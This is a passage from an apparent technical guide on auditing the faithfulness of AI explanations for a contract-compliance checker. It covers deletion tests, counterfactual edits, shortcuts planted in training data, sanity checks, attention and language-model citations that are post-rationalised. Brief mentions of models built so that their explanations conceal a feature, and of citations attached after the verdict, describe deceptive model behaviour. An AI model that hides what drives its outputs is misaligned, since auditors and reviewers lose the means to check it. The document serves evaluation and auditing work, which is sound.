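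Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores don't mean much without a comparison, so ERASER also scored randomly chosen words. It removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words to measure comprehensiveness, kept only those words to measure sufficiency, and averaged the falls in the model's predicted probability. On film reviews, LIME's highest-ranked words had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, against 0.06 for random words. On a fact-checking dataset, the words with the most attention had a sufficiency of 0.12, the same as random words.

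The sufficiency of clause 12 needs the same check. If the invoicing clause alone also scored 0.88, the system would be giving high scores to any short text, and the figure of 0.04 would not be evidence about clause 12. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) describes an earlier proposal with a similar purpose, which adjusts sufficiency for the model's performance on an empty input.

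### EXCLAIM on GDPR agreements

*Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) applied both measures to data processing agreements. Its approach, EXCLAIM, pairs a GDPR requirement with a piece of text from an agreement, and a model predicts whether the text meets the requirement. One requirement is that the processor help the controller consult the supervisory authorities. The test set had 1,511 such pairs from eight agreements.

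The researchers compared four models, two of them pre-trained on legal text, and scored the words with gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. LIME had the best comprehensiveness for three of the models. These are LIME's results, averaged over different amounts of text removed or kept.

| Model | Comprehensiveness: all | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | Sufficiency: all | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
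|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −0.19 |

For Legal-RoBERTa, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the score by 0.67 on average, so the model clearly depended on them. The comparison has no figures for removing random words, so it is unclear how much more the model depended on the top-ranked words than on others. The researchers found no significant effect of legal pre-training on faithfulness.

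Comprehensiveness was higher when the model was right, and Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that faithfulness is associated with accuracy. That would be a problem for reviewers, who most need a dependable highlight when the system is wrong. However, the "correct" and "incorrect" groups may not match their labels. Legal-BERT's averages are consistent with each other only if about 16 percent of its predictions were in the "correct" group, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 score of 0.86.

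An average sufficiency score can mislead. The average closest to zero, and so apparently the best, was 0.006, for Legal-BERT with SHAP. It combines 0.367 on correct predictions, where the highlighted words alone were far from enough, with −0.061 on incorrect ones, where the model became slightly more confident without the rest of the text.

Ikhwantri and Marijan doubt that sufficiency is a reliable measure for legal compliance when the highlight consists of single words, because a few salient words can be ambiguous without their sentence. They think it may work better for whole sentences or paragraphs. Their experiment removes words from short texts, so it doesn't test that idea or show how a system would respond to losing one clause from a hundred-page agreement.

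### The objection to deletion

Deletion tests share a weakness with LIME's altered copies, since such broken text may not have appeared in the model's training data. The model's score might fall because the deleted words were evidence or because the remaining text is unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues (2019).

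Hase, Xie and Bansal don't think this objection succeeds as it stands. They argue that with a single trained model, there is no doubt about what caused the fall, because the tester changed only the words. A different model that had learned to handle gaps might have responded differently.

They raise a different objection instead. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on text unlike that data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random numbers used to start training. Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To test a word's importance, software replaces it with a blank marker and has the model score the marker. The model never saw the marker in this training, so the marker's score is largely accidental, and the word's measured importance depends on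 that score.

Both points apply to the contract. If deleting clause 12 lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.85, that is a fact about the system, but it is less certain that the drop predicts how the system will treat a real agreement without such a clause.

Deleting a whole clause probably disrupts an agreement less than deleting scattered words, since real agreements differ in which clauses they contain. But deleting clause 12 still makes the numbering jump from 11 to 13 and leaves cross-references to a missing clause. The objection applies more strongly to sufficiency, because an agreement consisting of clause 12 alone doesn't resemble any that a company would sign.

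Some outputs are also hard to reverse by deletion. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) points out that removing words from an inoffensive comment will hardly ever make it toxic. A deletion test would then rate the explanation poorly whatever its quality. In compliance documents, deletion can also create a new breach. If a tester removes the mandatory audit clause as a "random" control, the score may rise. *Robust Infidelity* also found that such measures vary substantially between comparable models, so a higher comprehensiveness figure alone is not a good reason for a compliance team to prefer one vendor to another.

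### Retraining, masking and natural replacements

Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers delete the supposedly important words from the dataset, train a new model on what is left, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random words. Because the new model was trained on text with gaps, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

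Madsen and colleagues point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and tests a new model instead of the one in use. They also note that the deletions can leak the correct answer, because the choice of what to remove may depend on it. Duplicated evidence is a problem here too. If the new model can learn the answer from the schedule, its accuracy doesn't drop, and the result looks the same as if clause 12 had never mattered. For a company that buys a contract checker, the decisive drawback is that the test uses a new model, since the company wants to know about the vendor's model and usually cannot retrain it.

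The alternative is to train the original model to handle missing words. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with most of its words removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Madsen and colleagues left half of each training batch intact and hid a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model for tasks such as classification. Training took longer, but average performance on normal text did not fall across 16 datasets.

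In the same experiments, RoBERTa after ordinary training, without hidden words, did worse than a rule that always picks the most common answer when every word was hidden. In a statistical check, texts with hidden words consistently resembled the model's familiar inputs only if its training had included such texts.

This is a good reply for a vendor that trains its own classifier, because the vendor tests the same model it sells. It is less useful for tools built on a general-purpose language model. Madsen and colleagues worked with a type of model that already learns by filling in hidden words, and they expect the method to be harder to transfer to models that generate text. One option they mention is to tell such a model that the document contains redactions.

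Testers can also avoid gaps by replacing the hidden words with other natural text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model, the editor, to fill in missing words so that the text would point to a different answer. They hid the 10 percent of words with the highest importance scores and had the editor fill them in. If the first model's answer did not change, they hid another 10 percent, up to half the text. The fewer words the editor had to replace to change the answer, the more faithful the scores.

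The study also measured how many altered texts were unusual, meaning that the model under test assigned them a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. For a general-purpose model, tested on 200 film-review sentences with three scoring methods, deleting words made 20 to 81 percent of the texts unusual. Replacing words with a mask marker made at least 93 percent unusual, while the editor's fluent replacements made between 1 and 11 percent unusual. For the same model, the rankings of the scoring methods were consistent whichever editor filled the gaps, whereas deletion and masking gave conflicting rankings.

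For a version of the same model that the researchers had trained on the task, almost none of the altered texts were unusual, even after plain deletion. But Madsen and colleagues, using a different check, found that deletion was not safe for a specialised RoBERTa classifier, so a vendor would have to test its own model.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor that writes natural replacements may change the answer by exploiting a shortcut in the model under test. For example, replacing clause 12 with another supplier's standard wording might remove the flag because the system associates that wording with good agreements. A person who rewrites the clause can make the same mistake.

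### Rewriting the clause

A counterfactual edit changes only one part of the input to see whether the output changes. For a contract, the most informative edit usually corrects the alleged breach. A lawyer rewrites clause 12 so that the supplier must give thirty days' written notice of any new sub-processor and the company may object. The lawyer makes the same correction in the schedule and changes nothing else. The result is a complete agreement of the kind the system routinely processes, so the objection to deletion largely doesn't apply. The edit also shows whether correcting the problem would clear the flag, which is useful for the company to know.

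If the flag disappears, the system depended on something in the rewritten text. If it stays, the agreement may contain another breach, the lawyer may have missed another copy of the clause, or the system may have based the flag on something other than the highlighted text.

The next edit tests the suspected hidden cause. The lawyer restores the unlawful clause 12 and replaces the supplier's name with an invented one wherever it occurs, including the signature block and the email addresses. She also changes the footer and the numbering style. The breach is still there, so a sound system should still flag the agreement. If the flag disappears, the system was relying on who wrote the contract. The lawyer can then change the name, the footer and the numbering separately to find out which mattered.

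These edits need controls. A paraphrase of clause 12 that keeps the breach shows whether the system reacts to what the clause provides or to a phrase such as "at its own discretion". A harmless rewrite of an unhighlighted clause, matched to clause 12 in length and amount of change, shows whether any edit of that size would remove the flag. Repeated runs of the original agreement show how much the output varies without any edits.

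The table gives the expected results for three simple systems.

| Edit | Relies on what clause 12 provides | Reacts to the word "discretion" | Relies on the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct clause 12 and drop the word "discretion" | Flag disappears | Flag disappears | Flag stays |
| Paraphrase clause 12 without "discretion" but keep the breach | Flag stays | Flag disappears | Flag stays |
| Replace the name, footer and numbering | Flag stays | Flag stays | Flag disappears |
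| Rewrite a matched clause harmlessly | Flag stays | Flag stays | Flag stays |
| Put the original clause 12 into another supplier's lawful agreement | Flag appears | Flag appears | No flag |

The first edit alone cannot distinguish between the first two systems. A company that made only that edit would conclude that its checker understands sub-processor clauses, even if a supplier could get the same terms past it by rewording them. The last edit also shows whether the system misses breaches in agreements from suppliers other than the suspect one.

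Real systems may combine these causes. Suppose the template and clause 12 each raise the score by 0.30, and neither alone is enough for a flag. Correcting the clause then removes the flag, but so does replacing the template. The highlight on clause 12 is faithful but incomplete, because it omits the template, which contributed just as much. Such mixtures are easier to detect from scores than from verdicts, because a score can change without crossing the threshold.

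An analyst can test a money-laundering alert the same way. The analyst can change the nine cash deposits to amounts that a shop might plausibly take in, keep the total and the dates the same, and see whether the alert disappears. Then the analyst can restore the deposits and change the postcode. The edited data has to remain believable, because a mismatch between a rural postcode and daily city-centre card payments could itself trigger an alert.

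The method's main weakness is that the tester has to think of the hidden cause. A tester who never suspects the footer, for example, will not edit it. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in a model, so they already know the cause. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also use activation patching, which changes its calculations directly. Buyers of a finished product can seldom do either.

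### Models behind an interface

Many contract tools rely on a language model that another company hosts, and the tester often gets no score. Without one, the tester cannot calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency in their original form, but can run the tool repeatedly and use the flag rate instead. If the tool flags the original agreement in 19 of 20 runs and the corrected one in 4 of 20, the flag rate has fallen from 95 to 20 percent. The tester should alternate the two versions within a short period, because the host may update the model without notice.

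Sun describes a related test for a model's written explanations. The tester inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention that word, the explanation is unfaithful. Sun reports that Siegel and colleagues adapted this test in 2025 to closed models that don't reveal probabilities. A tester could apply the idea to highlights by adding a line to the footer of an unflagged agreement. If the system now flags the agreement and highlights clause 12, which has not changed, the highlight has left out the line that changed the result.

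The test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing it does not prove faithfulness. According to Sun, critics argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the same internal process produced both the answer and the explanation. Consistency under realistic edits still matters to a compliance department, because a highlight that fails the test has misled the reviewer.

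*Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) provides a template for the edit to the supplier's name. It studied language models acting as judges, which compared two summaries of a document and explained their preference. One summary came from a language model and the other from an older method. Only the labels on the summaries changed between conditions. The judge was given no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, or an impressive badge that carried no information. In another condition, it got the swapped labels first and then the true ones.

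Across 1,000 summaries, the judges' explanations changed substantially with the labels and badges. Tapwal and colleagues separately count cases where a label changes the verdict and cases where it changes only the explanation. For example, a contract checker might flag the same agreement whichever of two suppliers is named, but highlight clause 12 for one and clause 19 for the other. Someone who compared only the verdicts would miss that the name had affected what the reviewer was told to read.

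They also tried a remedy in which the judge first wrote notes with cited passages for each criterion, could not change them afterwards, and had to base its scores on the notes alone. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to the labels. The Default Assistant similarly extracts quotes before it decides. However, the experiment concerned summaries, so the effect of a supplier's name on a contract checker still needs to be measured.

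Writing hundreds of edits by hand is slow, and language models can help. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, ask a model to change one concept in a text and keep the others as they are. For example, it might remove the sensitivity to light from a patient's description of a headache that gets worse in bright light. The software rejects the edit if the intended concept did not change, or if more than one or two others did. It then sends the model a description of what went wrong and has it try again, stopping after five failed attempts.

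The procedure needs only prompts and answers, so it works through an interface. The study used it on three models, including Google's Gemini 2 Flash. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues wanted to map how a model connects concepts, so they had the same model write the edits, check them and make the predictions. An audit needs more independence, because if the model wrongly classifies a rewritten clause as compliant with Article 28(2), it will approve the edit and drop the flag, and the mistake will count as a success. A lawyer should therefore check at least a sample of the edits.

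### An audit of 200 flags

A successful edit is evidence about only one flag, so a company has to repeat the test on many flags to learn about the system. In a hypothetical audit, the company collects flagged agreements in which lawyers have found only one breach, in the highlighted clause, and draws 200 of them at random. Every highlight in the sample therefore supports its flag, and the audit only has to test whether the system relied on the highlighted clause.

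The lawyers prepare two new versions of each agreement. In one, they correct the highlighted clause, and in the other, they make a harmless change of similar size to a matched clause that isn't highlighted. The company runs each version through the AI several times and takes the majority verdict.

| Edit | Flags removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the highlighted clause | 120 of 200 | 60 percent |
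| Rewrite a matched clause | 16 of 200 | 8 percent |

The 95 percent interval for the first share is about 53 to 67 percent, from the usual approximation

$$0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{200}}\approx0.60\pm0.07$$

The 8 percent is the background rate, since some flags are so close to the threshold that any edit, or chance alone, will remove them. The difference between the two edits is 52 percentage points. Its margin of error depends on how many agreements lost their flag under both edits, but even in the worst case the interval runs from about 43 to 61 points. In agreements of this kind, the content of the highlighted clause affects the flag far more often than the content of a similar clause elsewhere.

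This result does not show that 60 percent of the highlights are faithful. Some of the 120 flags would have disappeared after any edit. Others may have depended on the template as well as the clause, or on a particular word in the clause instead of its legal effect. The lawyers can test for dependence on wording by paraphrasing the 120 clauses without fixing the breach. If 30 of those flags disappear too, the system probably reacted to the wording in many of those 30 cases.

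The other 80 highlights are not necessarily unfaithful either, because the lawyers may have overlooked a second copy of the clause or another breach. But if they look again and find nothing, the system is flagging agreements with no known fault. Whatever the cause, that is a serious defect for the people who have to clear the flags, because a flag remains even after the supplier has corrected exactly what the highlight marked.

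The total may also hide differences between types of agreement. Suppose 100 of the agreements use suppliers' templates and 100 were drafted from scratch, and the correction removes 30 flags from the first group and 90 from the second. The highlights are then less informative for the template agreements. To look for the cause, the company can restore the unlawful clause in the 70 template agreements that kept their flags and replace their names, footers and numbering. If most of those flags then disappear, they depended on the details that were replaced.

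The audit covers only correct flags. It doesn't test highlights on false alarms, which may be far more numerous, or breaches that the system never flagged. For the false alarms, lawyers could reword the highlighted clause in lawful agreements without changing its effect and check whether the flag remains. For the missed breaches, they could insert unlawful clauses into lawful agreements from many suppliers and count the flags that appear. All these figures apply to one version of the system, so the company would need to repeat the audit when the vendor changes the model.

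## Do importance scores find what a classifier uses?

Unlike an audit by editing, a method that scores every word could in principle reveal that a classifier relies on a footer nobody suspected. Checking whether importance scores do this is hard because nobody knows for certain what a trained classifier uses. Comparing the highlights with the passages a lawyer would choose measures only plausibility.

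Researchers get around this by planting a shortcut in the training data and confirming that the classifier has learned it. They then know one feature the classifier uses and can check whether the importance scores rank it first.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had marked as toxic or harmless. They invented marker words that appeared nowhere in the data and inserted them at random places in copies of real texts. The markers alone determined each copy's label. Adding these copies made each dataset 20 percent larger.

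The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single marker word determined the label. In another, the marker determined the label only if a second marker was also present. In the last, every text contained both markers and their order determined the label. The two-word versions imitate a real fault in film-review classifiers, which can learn to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, although "3" alone means nothing.

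Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, they were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, no better than chance, so the other words could not have revealed the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would not have detected the fault.

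Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranked at the top (first for a single marker, in the top two for a pair). They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older design that processes text word by word. These are the results for whole film reviews.

| Method | BERT: one marker | BERT: marker plus second word | BERT: order of two markers | LSTM: one marker | LSTM: marker plus second word | LSTM: order of two markers |
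|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The plain gradient ranked first or tied for first on every BERT shortcut. On the LSTM, it ranked last when the order of the markers mattered, while multiplying the gradient by the input, the worst method for BERT, ranked first. All four methods were perfect when the LSTM's shortcut was a single marker, so a vendor who tested only that case would not know which method to trust for a pair of markers.

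A precision near 0.5 on a pair can mean that the method found one word and missed the other. On the toxic comments, a reader had to go through an average of 13 words in the plain gradient's ranking for the LSTM to find both markers. If a contract checker reacts to a footer only when it appears together with a certain numbering style, a highlight of this quality might mark the footer and leave out the numbering.

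Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient gives several hundred numbers for each word, which software has to reduce to one. For BERT, using their overall size gave precisions of 0.87 to 1.00 across all datasets and shortcuts, while averaging them gave 0.34 to 0.46. When the shortcut was a single marker in whole film reviews, the precision of Integrated Gradients for BERT was 0.99, 0.59 or 0.28, depending on the baseline. LIME did better with 1,000 altered copies of a text than with 100, but using 3,000 improved it little further. Buyers therefore learn little about the quality of a tool's highlights from being told that it uses Integrated Gradients, unless the vendor also gives the settings.

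These figures come from one training run per model, and the planted shortcuts predicted the label perfectly. A supplier's template is a less reliable sign of a bad agreement, so a real classifier would probably combine it with genuine evidence, and the template might be harder to find. A vendor could still run the same test on contracts by adding an invented reference code to some of its training agreements, retraining the classifier, and checking whether the highlights mark the code.

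### Methods that disagree about the same case

Bastings and colleagues also apply four methods to one sentence from a film review. The plain gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, Integrated Gradients gave it a middling score, and the other two methods gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked actors' names with good reviews could find evidence for and against this in the same sentence.

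*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. That figure is a share of people, so a compliance department can't use it to estimate how often two methods would disagree about one of its contracts.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the agreement whose schedule repeats clause 12, the system's score is 0.92 with both copies, 0.85 with either one, and 0.20 with neither. Deleting clause 12 lowers the score by only 0.07. SHAP gives the clause 0.36, the average of the 0.65 it adds when it is included before the schedule and the 0.07 it adds when it is included after. If a liability clause adds 0.10 whatever else is present, deletion ranks it first, while SHAP ranks clause 12 and the schedule above it. Both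 calculations are correct, but the reviewer would see a different clause highlighted depending on the method.

Vendors can therefore choose whichever method produces the highlights customers like best. Another reason for caution about LIME is that it can give a score to a word that is absent from the text, as Palikhe and colleagues note in *Towards Transparent AI*. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a model so that its explanations conceal a feature it uses.

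*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more often. That would make a product look more consistent, but two methods can agree and both miss the footer. Disagreement is more informative, because the compliance team can use it to choose which flags to test with an edit. In 2026, Sun concluded that no single measure of explanation quality is enough for every task.

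### What the impossibility result rules out

Better settings cannot remove every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, importance scores from "complete" and "linear" methods can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how the model behaves. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of the two models' scores.

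An invented case shows how this can happen. Two systems score accounts on one input, the number of cash deposits just under the reporting threshold. Both give 0.10 to an account with no such deposits and 0.70 to an account with nine. With no such deposits as the baseline, a complete method must give the deposits an importance of 0.60 in both systems, because it has to account for the whole difference and the deposits are the only input.

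But the systems may treat an account with eight deposits differently. In one, each deposit raises the score, so eight deposits give 0.65. The other has learned that accounts with many deposits usually belong to ordinary shops, so its score peaks at 0.75 for eight deposits and then declines. An investigator cannot tell from the 0.60 whether one fewer deposit would have lowered the score.

The theorem shows that, for an unknown neural network, nobody can reliably infer from a SHAP value alone what would happen if the data changed slightly, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, or what an applicant should change to get a different decision. It doesn't show that the scores mislead on every model, and Bastings and colleagues found settings that located planted words almost perfectly.

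Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex scoring methods. For the two systems above, that means entering eight deposits and reading the score. For a contract, it means rewriting clause 12 and running the model again.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Another check, which needs no planted shortcut, is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. If the highlight stays the same after the replacement, it doesn't depend on what the model learned and can't be evidence of it.

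Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to image classifiers, where highlights are bright regions on a picture. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. The plain gradient's highlights changed, but those of Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values and produces sharper pictures, did not. These unchanged highlights looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

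In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe", and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the pictures. They concluded that looking at highlights is a poor way to judge them.

A contract-review tool could behave like the edge detector. If it highlighted the clause headed "Sub-processors" whenever its classifier raised a data-protection flag, it would show the same clause whether the classifier was well trained or flagged agreements at random. Lawyers would find the highlight sensible in both cases.

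Later work showed that the check is less decisive than it seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributed some of the failures to the choice of pictures. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on an empty background, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the right object for the trained network and gave a different result for the untrained one, so it passed the check.

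In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found problems with both the scoring and the scrambling in the scrambling check. The usual measure rewards highlights that change, and pure noise changes the most, so a method that marks random pixels scores very well. Scrambling only the later layers also leaves the early ones intact. If those early layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass can't affect the output before or after the scrambling, so a faithful highlight should leave it unmarked both times. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the pictures with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that had done better on the scrambling check.

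Researchers still use the check to validate new methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations between original and scrambled highlights of −0.24 to 0.30 when the scrambling spread through successive layers. Scrambling only the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92, so a method can look responsive or unresponsive depending on how much of the network the tester scrambles. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because noise would also produce low similarity. A vendor that reports a pass has shown that its highlights vary with the model. It still needs a test with a planted shortcut or an edit to show that they mark the right text.

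### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to avoid these difficulties because the model computes them and uses them in its prediction. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* tested this by searching for substitute weights that left the prediction unchanged, and by comparing attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between attention and gradients in LSTM models was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In simpler models that process each word separately before averaging, it was 0.48 to 0.84. The LSTM mixes information between words before it weighs them, which may explain much of the gap.

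Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with gradients and deletion but disputed the experiment with substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time, without changing the part of the model that computes them. An average film review has 179 words, so many sets of weights give the same total, and finding one shows little about what a trained model would do. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave every word equal weight and found that accuracy on two news-sorting tasks barely fell. They argued that those tasks could not settle the question because the models did not need attention to do them.

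They then set a harder test by training complete models to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. This worked, though the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's. To see whether the substitute attention weights were as informative as the originals, they tried both, along with equal weights, in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.700 with the substitutes and 0.863 with equal weights. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the scores were 0.753, 0.503 and 0.404, in the same order. On a task about anaemia, the substitutes did as well as the originals.

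The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention contains information about which words matter, but they too warned against treating it as the only true explanation of a prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar view in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after altering the attention weights in trained classifiers and finding that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises later work, including an argument that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task.

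*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why a language model sometimes uses a word after being told not to, supports the cautious reading. In the hardest cases, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 both times. A heatmap of the instruction would therefore have looked almost the same whether or not the model obeyed. A contract checker could likewise give clause 12 the same attention in an agreement it flags and in one it passes.

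### A 2026 test on court judgments

Most of these experiments used film reviews or photographs. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A classifier predicts from the facts of a case which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state allegedly violated. The study examines whether training a model to be less biased also changes how faithful its explanations are.

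The researchers used LegalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text. It accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 80 percent of the judgments are longer, so they kept only the first 256 tokens and the last 256. Even a faithful method can't highlight the missing middle. A reviewer who doesn't know about the cut might assume that the model processed the middle and that it had little effect on the result.

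To reduce bias, the researchers added a training penalty based on a psychological theory that stereotypes sort social groups by warmth and competence. The penalty pushed apart the model's internal representations of 38 pairs of opposites on those two scales. They trained the model with and without the penalty from five random starting points. For 200 test judgments, they scored the words with SHAP, repeated the analysis with Integrated Gradients, and measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness by hiding words.

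The penalty did not reduce bias, measured as the gap between groups in how often the model predicted a violation. The researchers grouped judgments by whether they contained certain words about gender or ethnicity. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, got worse in all five runs.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
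|---|---|---|
| Gap between gender groups | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap between ethnicity groups | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| F1 score | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 1 percent of words kept | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 5 percent kept | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 10 percent kept | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Results for Integrated Gradients moved in the same direction, and comprehensiveness hardly changed. When the researchers paired the same words at random, so the pairs no longer expressed opposites, sufficiency worsened by a similar amount. The effect therefore came from this type of penalty in general, not from stereotypes.

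The experiment shows that explanations can change while bias stays the same. It cannot show how a successful correction would affect faithfulness, because the penalty failed to make the model fairer. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly, and they cite two studies with similar evidence. Brandl and colleagues (2024) found fairness and explainability largely unrelated on the same collection of judgments. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations could expose individual biased predictions of hate speech but were unreliable for choosing the fairer model.

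The sufficiency figures need careful interpretation. Without the penalty, keeping ten times as many words made almost no difference, and with it, keeping more words made the result worse. A good ranking should bring the prediction closer to the original as more of its top words return. The study did not compare these words with randomly chosen ones, so the flat figures may partly reflect how LegalBERT reacts to a mostly blank page, a possibility El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran the model only 128 times per judgment to estimate SHAP values for up to 512 tokens, which makes the individual scores rough.

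Even so, the comparison between the two models matters to anyone who buys a classifier, because a change in training worsened SHAP sufficiency by 24 to 41 percent while leaving accuracy roughly the same. A vendor that retrains its model for an unrelated reason could alter the highlights in the same way, and the customer would not be able to tell from the usual accuracy report.

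## Do language models rely on the clauses they cite?

When a language model flags an agreement and cites clause 12, the citation may be post-rationalised, meaning that the model reached its verdict without the clause and then attached the citation. Researchers have studied how citations arise by changing the documents, the question or the model's internal numbers and recording what happens to the answer and the citation. None of the studies reported here tested a deployed compliance tool. Most used small open models and short passages, so they are better evidence of how citations go wrong than of how often they do.

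### Planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. In its answers, the model linked short phrases such as "Emperor penguin" to the passages it cited. The researchers copied one of these phrases to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone adds no information about the question, so a model that cites what it used has no reason to cite the altered passage.

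| Passage that received the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12 percent |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57 percent |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55 percent |

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", but this figure is the highest of three rates at which the model took bait that the researchers had planted. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a share of the citations in current systems, which the experiment did not measure. Estimating the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised would require testing a sample of citations from unaltered documents.

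The rates also seem to count only the new answers in which the old phrase reappeared, which were 63 to 70 percent of the total. The 12 percent, for example, is 116 of 936 cases, although the researchers had built 1,344 cases with random passages.

Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with this control on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When they planted words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved to it in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages, compared with zero when no words were planted.

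The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen the passages because the model already cited them, so this rate does not isolate the effect of planting. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence that the planted words came from, the rate was 11 to 20 percent.

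These rates are far below 57 percent, but the two experiments differ in more than the model. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, whereas Command R+ attaches citations to individual phrases and can cite several passages at once. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared. Their rates differ fivefold between datasets, which is another reason not to apply any of these figures to a contract checker.

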